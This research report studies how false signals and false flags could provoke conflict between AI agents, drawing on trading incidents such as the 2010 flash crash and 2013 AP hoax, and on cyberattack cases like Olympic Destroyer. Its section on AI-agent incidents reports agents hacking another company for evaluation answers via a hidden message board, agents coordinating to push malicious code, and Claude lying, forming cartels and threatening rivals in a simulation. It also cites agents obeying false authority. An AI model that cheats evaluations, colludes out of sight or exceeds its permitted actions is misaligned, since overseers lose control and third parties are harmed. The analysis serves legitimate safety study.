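False and hostile input already reaches agents in ordinary use. *When Agents Talk* (2026) analyses more than 228,000 posts on Moltbook and finds adversarial material even in the main working communities, where agents exchange tools and advice. It does not establish whether reading this material changed the agents' behaviour.

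No published experiment seems to have shown an outsider's input making separately owned agents harm each other. Existing experiments test only one step between false input and conflict, or at most a few in a row. False input reached agents and often worked, and agents sometimes blamed an innocent peer or attacked another agent on an outsider's orders, but no deceived agent harmed a rival that then retaliated. The rates for separate steps can't simply be multiplied to estimate how likely the whole sequence is. For instance, the 82% rate for false authority in TAMAS measures how often older models performed a forbidden action for their own user's team, and an agent that obeys a supposed administrator doesn't necessarily see anyone as an enemy.

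## False signals in automated markets and other deployed systems

Automated trading programs have been acting on false signals in real markets for years. They are much simpler than AI agents, but they work for different owners, react to each other within milliseconds and lose money when they are wrong. Records of three episodes, from 2010, 2013 and 2025, are detailed enough to reconstruct events almost minute by minute.

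### The flash crash and the spoofer

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news could explain the fall, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It fell nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

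The first official explanation of the Flash Crash involved no deception. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders bought and sold more.

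High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and very fast, at first absorbed some of the selling, then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

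Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Those accounts made up 34% of E-mini volume over the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. The true automated share that day must have been higher, because the mutual fund's automated selling program wasn't one of the 16. The high-frequency traders reacted to price changes during the crash much as they had on the days before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and the market could collapse without any program malfunctioning.

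In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of helping to create the conditions for it by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them so that they stayed at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. To any program reading the list of orders, they looked like heavy selling that was about to happen. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash this went on for more than two hours and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

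Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim against a millisecond-by-millisecond record of the orders. They found a surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, at price levels consistent with Sarao's spoofing. But on the days they studied, imbalances so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and think the mutual fund's sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain it. They can't rule out that some firm's program was monitoring for this kind of imbalance, because trading firms keep their code secret.

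In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In a proposed settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he also admitted the allegations in its complaint, including that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini's price on the day of the crash. His plea and admissions establish that he sent false signals, but they are weak evidence about how much of the crash those signals caused, because Sarao, like the economists, could not see inside the other programs.

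He doesn't seem to have wanted a crash. The CFTC described a scheme to profit from small, temporary price movements, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody could have foreseen a larger effect. If his orders did contribute, false signals meant to cause small price movements helped cause a crash.

### A hoax that lasted two minutes

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. A Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes, according to *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016). *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* reports that the companies in the index lost $136.5 billion in value. An AP reporter called the post a hoax 132 seconds after it appeared, and four seconds later a White House correspondent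 wrote that the account seemed to have been hacked. Prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen.

Two weeks later, regulators still hadn't identified who sold first, Rogow (2013) reported in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*. The traders and programmers he spoke to suspected a program that searched news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". A small firm could have run it. Its selling would then have set off momentum programs, which trade in the direction prices are already moving.

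If they were right, most of the programs that sold didn't need to process the hoax at all. As in the later rounds of the warehouse fight, the programs were responding to a real event, in this case a fall in prices.

Some firms avoided the crash. Rogow reports that their programs compared the post with dozens of other indicators, including whether other verified sources had the story and where related tweets were coming from. When nothing confirmed the post, automatic "kill switches" stopped them from trading. Anthropic's test of lying informants measured a similar ability, but these firms found the extra sources themselves.

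Checking can cost traders money, though, and Baldauf and Mollner's study of traders who post standing offers to buy and sell gives an idea of how much. After the hoax, the faster traders withdrew their outdated offers before anyone could exploit them, then got to the front of the queue at the new prices. The slower ones were left trading at the old prices. A faster firm gained 79 Canadian cents a second relative to a slower one, comparable to what an average firm normally earns from such offers.

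That figure values each trade at the price just before the hoax came to light, so it measures what speed would have been worth if the news had been true. Most news is true, and a trading program may have to react to hundreds of pieces of information a day, so a firm that stops to verify each one will usually lose to faster firms.

The share of automated traders in the sell-off is unknown. Baldauf and Mollner cite an estimate that high-frequency trading made up 49% of American trading volume in 2013, but that is an average for the year, not for those two minutes.

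The hackers may not have been thinking about the stock market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes a group that attacked governments and news organisations it considered hostile to the Syrian government. The announcement mentions the White House hoax but not its effect on share prices.

### A headline that the market seemed to confirm

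By 7 April 2025, share prices had been falling for days because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Share prices then rose, as Czopek (2025) describes in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*.

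| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise. Trading desks are already passing around a headline that Trump is considering a pause. |
| 10:11 | An account with about 700 followers posts the headline on X. |
| 10:13 | An account with 850,000 followers repeats it. |
| 10:14 | A market news site warns that the source is unclear. At about the same time, the business channel CNBC repeats the claim on air. |
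| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it as well. |

A false report of a Trump tariff pause caused an 8% market swing in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). Reuters also ran the story, citing CNBC, and later withdrew it.

People treated the rise in prices as evidence for the headline. The owner of the larger X account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped convince them the headline was credible. The smaller account said it had been "regurgitating what the market was reacting to". CNBC's anchors brought up the claim to try to explain the rally. Each repetition gave traders another reason to buy, which made the headline look better confirmed. This circular confirmation arose without anyone arranging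 it, whereas Microsoft Research's testers had to create three fake accounts to produce the same effect.

This also exposes a weakness in the defence that worked in 2013. The cautious programs checked, among other things, how the broader market was moving. That check protects traders who make it early, but once enough others have acted on a false report, the market will appear to confirm it.

Automated trading probably made the swing larger. In a Bloomberg story quoted in MacDailyNews' *Wild stock swings amplified by headline-driven algorithmic trading bots, thin liquidity* (2025), the hedge fund manager Benn Eifert described a "daisy chain of buying reactions" among firms whose programs trade on news. Few traders were offering to buy or sell at the time, so large trades moved prices a long way. But the coverage gives no figure for the automated share, and people clearly did much of the spreading.

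Nobody has shown that anyone invented the headline on purpose. Axios attributes it to one person's misreading of Hassett's remarks, while Czopek found that its origin was still unclear. The correction took 24 minutes from the first rise in prices, compared with two minutes in 2013, possibly because the headline had no clear source. In 2013, AP's staff could disown a post from their own account, but in 2025 reporters had to find someone with the authority to deny the claim.

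Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day delay of some tariffs on every country except China. Traders who distrusted the White House's denial had been wrong about what Hassett said, but the policy turned out roughly as they expected.

### Pauses and cancelled trades

The E-mini's fall in 2010 ended with a five-second pause in trading, as there was no false report to correct. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Chicago exchange's system pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini's price more than six index points. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders can submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through. The exchange then holds an auction, like the one that opens each trading day, to find a starting price.

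After the pause, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The gap between buying and selling prices also quickly returned to normal, according to CFTC staff findings reported by FIA, a futures industry body. Five seconds is too short for people to investigate anything, so if the pause worked, it probably did so by breaking the chain of automatic sales and giving new buy orders time to collect.

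Aldrich and colleagues aren't convinced that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late at about the moment the crash started, and that the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the rules then in force required the reports to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they couldn't trust their data, and returned once they could tell which reports were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. The pause and the labels came too close together to separate their effects using this crash alone.

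The pause also covered only the E-mini, and stopping one part of a connected system doesn't stop programs elsewhere from reacting. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture were trading at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., after the E-mini had resumed trading. Three minutes later they sold for one cent, and a minute after that they were back at $39.51. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

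Exchanges can also cancel ("break" or "bust") trades after they are made. After the flash crash, a disproportionate number of the broken trades were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Cancellation can undo an individual loss, but by then other traders have acted on the bad price. The Chicago exchange's pause is meant to prevent this problem. Its six-point limit is the edge of a "no bust" range, within which the exchange lets trades stand.

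None of this helped in 2013, because the price move was too small. Baldauf and Mollner chose the hoax for their study partly because a larger one would probably have triggered circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, or the trading firms' own safety limits. A halt triggered by large price changes will miss a false report that does moderate damage, and a similar safeguard for AI agents would often have no price to monitor.

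### Traders don't hit back

The three episodes show false or misleading signals reaching programs with different owners, or at least how quickly such programs can amplify a disturbance. They offer almost no evidence about blame. The Chicago exchange doesn't publish the names behind orders and trades, so a program that loses money can't tell who it traded with. It can sell, withdraw its offers or stop trading, but it can't single out a trader to punish. This anonymity acts much like the "firewall" against escalation that Baliga and colleagues sketched.

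Selling can make selling more attractive to others, so traders' actions can be strategic complements even though no one is angry with anyone. But prices eventually fall far enough that somebody wants to buy, and a feud between two agents has no equivalent of that buyer to end it. Markets also have an operator who can halt everyone at once and regulators who can obtain a record of every trade. Even with those advantages, the US government took nearly five years after the 2010 flash crash to charge Navinder Sarao, and economists still disagreed with it about what he had caused.

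### Incidents among AI agents in use

AI agents at least sometimes know whom they are dealing with, so their record should be more informative about blame, but it is still short. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which its research strategist, Anderson, reviews three prominent incidents.

| Incident | What the agents did | Outsider's role |
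|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and together hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | During cybersecurity testing, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories. The model pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. | None |
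| GTG-1002, disclosed in 2025 | Copies of Claude carried out parts of a spying campaign that had been split into harmless-looking tasks. | A hacking group ran the agents and hid the purpose of the work from them |

None of the three cases involved an outsider setting agents against each other. In the first two, the agents cooperated when they were supposed to work separately, which is closer to collusion than to conflict. The hackers in the GTG-1002 case did deceive AI agents, but they wanted the agents to work together against other victims. Three prominent incidents aren't a full survey, though, and a successful provocation might go unrecognised.

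The OpenAI case shows how behaviour can spread between agents. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it, and they used methods that others had posted on a message board. OpenAI cleared the board once without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged them more than it changed them. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weakened refusals.

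Anderson expects such failures to be correlated. If many agents share an environment, such as one company's code or a popular website, a single feature of that environment could make them all misbehave at once. Similarly, in the 2013 hoax, one false post reached every program reading the same account.

The review's evidence on conflict comes from tests, and one result suggests that protecting agents from manipulation can make them more hostile. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8.

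## False flags in cyberattacks

Human hackers, unlike AI agents, have a documented record of framing others for their attacks that goes back at least a decade. For a few cases, security companies and governments have published enough to show how the hackers disguised their attacks and how investigators detected the deception.

Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, reserves the term "false flag" for cases where the attacker poses as someone who really exists, because a victim who retaliates will then hit whoever the attacker impersonated. An invented name may hide the attacker just as well, but it doesn't give the victim anyone to retaliate against.

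### Clues that attackers can fake

Investigators rely heavily on traces that attackers leave by accident. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *Wave your false flags!*, catalogued these traces and gave examples of attackers planting false ones. Both worked for Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow. Their main types are:

- *Times.* A program usually carries the time at which somebody built it. With enough related files, an investigator can reconstruct the attackers' working day and guess their time zone, but attackers can change the timestamps.
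- *Language.* Words left in the code can suggest the programmer's native language. Attackers can add words from another language or mix several.
- *Traces of construction.* Files may contain folder names from the programmer's computer and other metadata, meaning data that describe a file.
- *Tools.* An attacker can use malware (malicious software) that investigators associate with another group.
- *Claims of responsibility.* An attacker can speak in the name of a group that doesn't exist.

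Attackers learn which clues matter by reading the same reports as defenders, according to Kaspersky's *Wave your false flags!*, a summary of the paper. Publishing a clue that identifies one group therefore makes that clue less reliable, because other groups can then imitate it.

The summary also covers how much attribution a victim needs. A government considering sanctions or a counterattack has to know who was responsible, but a private company can often protect its network without knowing.

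### An attack with too many suspects

On the evening of 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, the Games' Wi-Fi, display monitors and website failed. Some spectators couldn't print their tickets. At a ski resort nearby, the lifts and gates stopped working, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. The organisers restored their systems within several hours, as CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* notes. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.)

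The cause was a self-spreading program, or worm, that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. It stole passwords from each computer it reached, added them to its own code and used them to enter the next computer. Another component, the wiper, destroyed files and backups and stopped machines from restarting. The US Department of Justice later said in an indictment that the attack had affected thousands of computers.

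Within days, researchers had connected the malware to three countries. On 12 February, the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese hacking groups. The same day, Cisco Talos, a security research group at the network company Cisco, described similarities to NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017 that Western governments attribute to Russia. Others linked the malware to the Lazarus Group, hackers whom researchers tie to North Korea. Two weeks later, Cisco Talos reviewed the evidence against each suspect. The table combines its assessment with Kaspersky's.

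| Suspect | Clue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The malware looked for a file with a name like those in a 2016 bank theft tied to Lazarus | Researchers had already published the names |
| North Korea | It overwrote only the start of large files, as a Lazarus program did | Researchers had published this as well |
| China | It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the group APT3 | The tool is based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
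| China | It generated encryption keys with a function otherwise seen only in malware from the group APT10 | The match covers a single function |
| Russia | It spread and gathered passwords much as NotPetya did | Anyone could copy the techniques, and the code differed |

Some of these clues may be accidental, because programmers reuse free software and two unrelated groups can easily end up with some of the same code. On 14 February 2018, the American security company Recorded Future warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* that an analyst who accepts a match of a few functions can build a coherent story about North Korea, China or Russia. The company had itself found overlaps with Lazarus malware, but it declined to name a culprit and suggested that the mixture of clues might be deliberate.

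Microsoft's security team also made a mistake when it announced that the malware contained EternalRomance, a leaked tool for breaking into Windows computers. It withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Cisco Talos found fragments in the malware that matched published code for a related tool, EternalBlue. The malware loaded these fragments but never used them. They may have been a trap for analysts or the remains of an abandoned feature.

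### A record that didn't fit its file

Kaspersky had meanwhile found a far stronger clue. On 13 February, its malware comparison system matched one feature of the wiper exactly to Lazarus files and to no other file, clean or malicious, that Kaspersky had seen.

The feature was the Rich header, a little-known record that Microsoft's programming software puts into most of the files it builds. It lists the tools that produced the file, their versions, and how many parts each tool contributed. Two files with the same list probably came from the same developers, so an exact match looked like proof that Lazarus had built the wiper.

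Some of Kaspersky's researchers doubted it because the rest of the case against North Korea was weak. Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the opening ceremony, and Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 characters or more, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". The researchers therefore checked whether the list matched the file it was supposed to describe.

Kaspersky's technical report describes how the list contradicted the rest of the file. According to the list, the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The list should therefore have included 2010 tools, but it had none. It perfectly matched the contents of an older Lazarus program, and Kaspersky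 concluded that somebody had copied it from there.

The mismatch is much better evidence of deception than the overlaps in code, which can have innocent explanations, because ordinary programming doesn't give one file an accurate description of another. Once the researchers had seen it, the best evidence against North Korea became evidence that someone wanted investigators to suspect North Korea.

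A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France, where the Games' IT contractor Atos has its headquarters, had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. This version shut computers down without the original's 60-minute delay, and its list of tools appeared genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers changed the program in a hurry and forgot to add the forgery.

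The file's timestamp was 10:42 GMT, or 7:42 p.m. in Korea. According to the American indictment, the attackers launched the wiper on the contractor's network at about 7:42 p.m. Timestamps are easy to fake, but the match suggests that this one was real, unless prosecutors got the launch time from the same file.

Kaspersky's method depended on evidence detailed enough to expose inconsistencies. A forger would have to keep thousands of features of a program consistent, but a line in a booking log contains little more than a name, a time and an action. A's agent in the warehouse could therefore have examined the forged entries closely and found nothing wrong.

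Exposing the forgery also didn't reveal who made it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself so that investigators would discover the forgery and clear the group. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, because attackers can't predict how skilled investigators will be, and an undetected forgery would have incriminated Lazarus.

The attackers had used some of the same privacy and hosting services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28, but someone could have been framing Sofacy too. Kaspersky had reported a year earlier that Lazarus itself planted Russian clues in attacks on banks. Kaspersky left open who was responsible when it published its findings on 8 March.

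### The case for naming nobody

Cisco Talos had reached a similar position on 26 February. It argued that the malware alone could not show who was responsible. Intelligence agencies with intercepted messages or informants might know more, but would be reluctant to reveal it. Talos also warned that each misattribution "gives adversaries something to hide behind", because a government accused of a real attack could later cite a security company's honest mistake in its defence.

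By then, anonymous American officials had told the *Washington Post* that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as part of its disguise. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) carried the story. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the evidence was classified, so the public couldn't verify the claim.

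Soon after the attack, the organisers' spokesman, Sung Baik-you, said they knew the cause but had decided with the International Olympic Committee not to reveal who was behind it, WGRZ reported. They therefore made no accusation against North Korea that they would later have had to take back.

Official public attribution came in October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of the GRU's Unit 74455. The indictment alleges that they studied Lazarus malware for months to imitate it, and that after launching the attack they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects. Britain also blamed the GRU, and said it had tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The indictment mentions only the North Korean disguise. No court had ruled on its allegations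 when the department announced them.

If the indictment is right, two of the officers worked on both programs, and the resemblance to NotPetya correctly pointed to Russia. In February 2018, however, that clue seemed no more reliable than the ones that pointed elsewhere, so an analyst who accused Russia because of it would have been right partly by luck.

### Did anyone want a quarrel?

The usual explanation for the attack is revenge for Russia's exclusion from the Games over doping. The indictment dates the preparations to 4 December 2017, the day before the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee. This timing is consistent with revenge if the attackers expected the decision.

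Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, wasn't convinced by this motive. He thought that if the Russians had tried to blame North Korea, they more likely wanted to disrupt something between North Korea, South Korea and the United States. That would make the attack a third-party provocation. But he said he didn't know, and the only evidence he offered was the choice of scapegoat.

Kaspersky suggested other possibilities, including a rehearsal in which the attackers planted false clues to see how researchers would react. It also noted that the attackers had enough access to do far more damage than they did.

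The mixed clues count somewhat against Schneier's suggestion, because evidence that implicates North Korea, China and Russia at once is more useful for hiding the attackers than for provoking retaliation against one of those countries. But if most of the Chinese and Russian clues were left unintentionally through shared code, the attackers may have tried to implicate only North Korea and failed.

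### Russian hackers as Islamic State

An earlier disguise needed much less technical skill. On 8 April 2015, hackers took all 11 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted threats on its Facebook page. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and claimed to act for Islamic State. France's interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, responded that the country was "up against determined terrorists", according to DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* (2015).

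The claim was easy to believe. In January, a group using the same name had taken credit for hijacking the social media accounts of the US military's Central Command. BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS* reports that Islamic State had also posted a video praising the Cyber Caliphate hours before the TV5Monde attack. An organisation that welcomes credit for an attack has little reason to deny responsibility, so the French could not expect the framed party to correct them.

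DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) reported that French investigators had turned their attention to APT28 in June. The American security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website sat in the same block of internet addresses as other APT28 systems and used the same server and registrar.

Investigators also said the malicious code was typed on a Cyrillic keyboard during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde*. The 2016 catalogue lists language and working hours among the clues attackers can fake, so these alone would have been a poor basis for accusing Russia, though the shared infrastructure was stronger evidence.

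Britain publicly blamed Russian military intelligence in October 2018. France did so on 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, in the Foreign Ministry's *Russia* (2025). The motive for the disguise is still unclear. FireEye's Jen Weedon thought the disguise might have been a distraction, or the whole attack might have been a test of whether the hackers could stop a broadcaster's transmissions.

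### Turla and the Iranian tools

Hackers can make an attack look like another group's work by using that group's real tools instead of forging a resemblance. In October 2019, a joint British and American advisory (NSA, 2019) described how Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers. Turla took their tools, lists of their victims and records of what they typed, and used their control servers to send its own malware to targets. The Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this.

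Turla's attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*. The investigation took two years, according to Computer Weekly. British advisories in 2017 and 2018 had described two of the tools used as Turla's, and analysts only later worked out that they were Iranian.

Two patterns distinguished Turla from the Iranian hackers. On some victims' machines, the first connection to a planted tool came from an address associated with the Iranians, and later connections came from Turla's systems. Turla also scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for one of the Iranians' backdoors (hidden ways into a computer). It had the keys to use the backdoors but lacked a complete list of their locations, which the group that installed them would have had.

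The components in this case were genuine, so the investigators had no badly forged one to find. They had to look at how somebody used the tools over time, across many victims, because a single victim could have examined its own computer thoroughly and still blamed Iran.

Making Iran look responsible may have been more a useful side effect for Turla than a goal. The advisory emphasises that the stolen access helped the group spy on targets it wanted, mostly in the Middle East.

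### Poland's name on an attack on Ukraine

The best-documented recent case, and the closest to third-party provocation, is the defacement of about 70 Ukrainian government websites on 14 January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. The hackers left a threat in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish that referred to painful episodes in Polish-Ukrainian history. Zetter writes in *What We Know and Don’t Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine* that the message seemed designed to look like the work of Polish patriots and to divide Ukraine from Poland.

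The image that carried the message also contained location data pointing to Warsaw. Res Publica reports that analysts at CSIRT MON, the Polish defence ministry's computer security team, suspected the attackers had meant to indicate the Polish army's General Staff. The coordinates instead led to the area around the Warsaw School of Economics.

Polish journalists quickly saw through the disguise, noticing that the Polish text didn't read like a native speaker's work and had probably come from Google Translate. Ukraine's information ministry said on the day of the attack that Russia and its proxies had long been trying to make "two friendly neighbors" quarrel, according to Coffee or Die (2022). Ukrinform's *Hackers behind cyber attack on Ukraine gov’t sites* (2022) reported that Poland's ambassador to the European Union blamed hackers affiliated with Russian services.

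Better Polish might not have made the false flag much more convincing, because Ukraine had good reason to expect an attack from Russia and little reason to expect one from Poland. North Korea had been a much better scapegoat in 2018 because it was known for cyberattacks.

The same operation used at least two other disguises. Alongside the defacements, the attackers used destructive malware that resembled a program falsely associated with Ukraine's special forces. The Record's *Ukrainian government calls out false flag operation in recent data wiping attack* (2022) quotes Ukrainian officials calling this an attempt to provoke. The attackers also left ransom notes, as if they were criminals after money, although they knew nobody could recover the data. In *Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks Announcing Charges*, Olsen described the notes as an effort to cover their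 tracks.

Who carried out each attack is less certain. According to CCDCOE's *Cyber operations against government systems in Ukraine (January 2022)*, Ukraine's preliminary view was that a group linked to Belarus might have defaced the sites, while it blamed Russia for the destructive malware. Russia denied involvement. In 2024, the United States charged five GRU officers and a civilian with hacking the Ukrainian government before the invasion.

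### What the cases can tell us

| Case | Who was framed | Who was fooled, and for how long | What exposed the deception | Known retaliation against the framed party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State | French authorities, for about two months | Internet infrastructure shared with APT28 | None for this attack |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, and perhaps China | Some security researchers, for days or weeks | A build record that contradicted its file | None |
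| Turla, exposed in 2019 | Iranian hackers | Possibly the victims, until the advisory | Patterns of access across many victims | None |
| Ukrainian websites, 2022 | Poland | Apparently no government | Unnatural Polish and an implausible suspect | None |

The last column may look reassuring, but it says little about whether provocation works, because most of these attackers probably weren't trying to provoke anyone. Turla was spying and had good reason to avoid a crisis. The attackers in the first two cases mainly gained cover or confusion, as far as anyone can tell. Only the Ukrainian defacement looks like a clear attempt to set two parties against each other. (The 2017 hack of Qatar's state news agency, which preceded a real break between Qatar and its neighbours, relied on invented quotations.)

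Maurer considers false flags "much more a tool of spycraft than warfare". He is discussing disguised attacks that send a private signal to one government, and these attacks have to stay small enough to avoid drawing attention or a major response. A provocateur wants a major response, so spies' past use of false flags may be a poor guide to what a provocateur would do.

The record also leaves out every false flag that succeeded completely, because such an attack is either attributed to the party it framed or listed as unsolved. Maurer expects that nobody will know for years which operations were false flags, except for those that a major state investigated with both intercepted communications and human sources. The known cases therefore can't show how common false flags are or how often they work. They probably also make forgers look clumsier than they are, since cases get into the record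 through mistakes such as a forgotten component or bad Polish.

If a false flag had led one state to attack another openly, investigators and journalists would have had strong reasons to re-examine who carried out the original cyberattack, and the framed state would have protested. No such cases appear among known cyberattacks, which is some evidence that they are rare. It is much weaker evidence about covert retaliation or small disputes, where the framed party may never learn why it was attacked. British and American intelligence agencies would be unlikely to spend two years investigating a dispute between two companies' booking agents.

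## Outsiders and conflict between states

Early on 24 May 2017, the hacked website of the Qatar News Agency, a state news service, published remarks that Qatar's emir had never made. By 5 June, four governments had cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. The most detailed account of the hack attributes it to one of those four governments, so this may not be a case of successful provocation by an outsider.

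### A false speech and a real blockade

The hackers put the fake quotations into a report on a military ceremony that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had attended. In the quotations, he called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, according to *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a *Washington Post* story carried by The Independent. Associated Press' *US intelligence* (2017) adds that he seemed to claim good relations with Israel.

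Qatar says it sent out alerts within 45 minutes that the report was false. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting the quotations. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media at once. Twelve days after the hack they cut ties with Qatar, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. The four then issued 13 "non-negotiable" demands, including closing the Qatari-funded broadcaster Al Jazeera.

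In early June, CNN reported that American investigators suspected Russian hackers. In July, US intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that newly analysed information confirmed that senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The intelligence officials didn't know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or hired somebody, so Russian hackers could still have been involved. They also didn't know whether any of the other three governments had taken part. The Emirati ambassador in Washington called the story false and said his country had "no role whatsoever". The American officials spoke anonymously and the CIA and FBI declined to comment, so the public can't check the evidence.

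If Russian hackers acted alone, this was third-party provocation. If the American officials are right, the UAE manufactured a pretext in an old quarrel of its own and was not deceived. The other three governments might still have been deceived, in which case the UAE misled its allies about a common rival.

Their behaviour makes that hard to believe. They had twelve days to consider the emir's denial before they closed their borders. Their complaints were also much older than the speech. In 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had accused Qatar of sheltering their dissidents and supporting the Muslim Brotherhood, and the 13 demands would have made as much sense if the emir had said nothing. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotations a pretext, as one would expect from the injured side. But the US State Department also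 suggested that the accusations about terrorism funding were a cover for older grievances.

Qatar's quick correction achieved almost nothing. Denying the 2013 White House hoax had worked because traders wanted to know the truth, but the governments blockading Qatar were much less interested in it.

The quarrel still did not lead to war. The United States had more than 10,000 troops at a base in Qatar and a fleet based in Bahrain, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson travelled between the capitals to mediate, although President Trump publicly supported the blockade. Attacking a country that hosted so many Americans must have looked unattractive, but nobody has shown that this prevented an attack. The blockade ended in January 2021 with a political agreement but no shared finding about who had hacked the news agency.

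### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq

A state can also blame the wrong enemy when no one has forged evidence. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department computer systems. The systems were unclassified, but the military used them to manage supplies and move its forces. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called it "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

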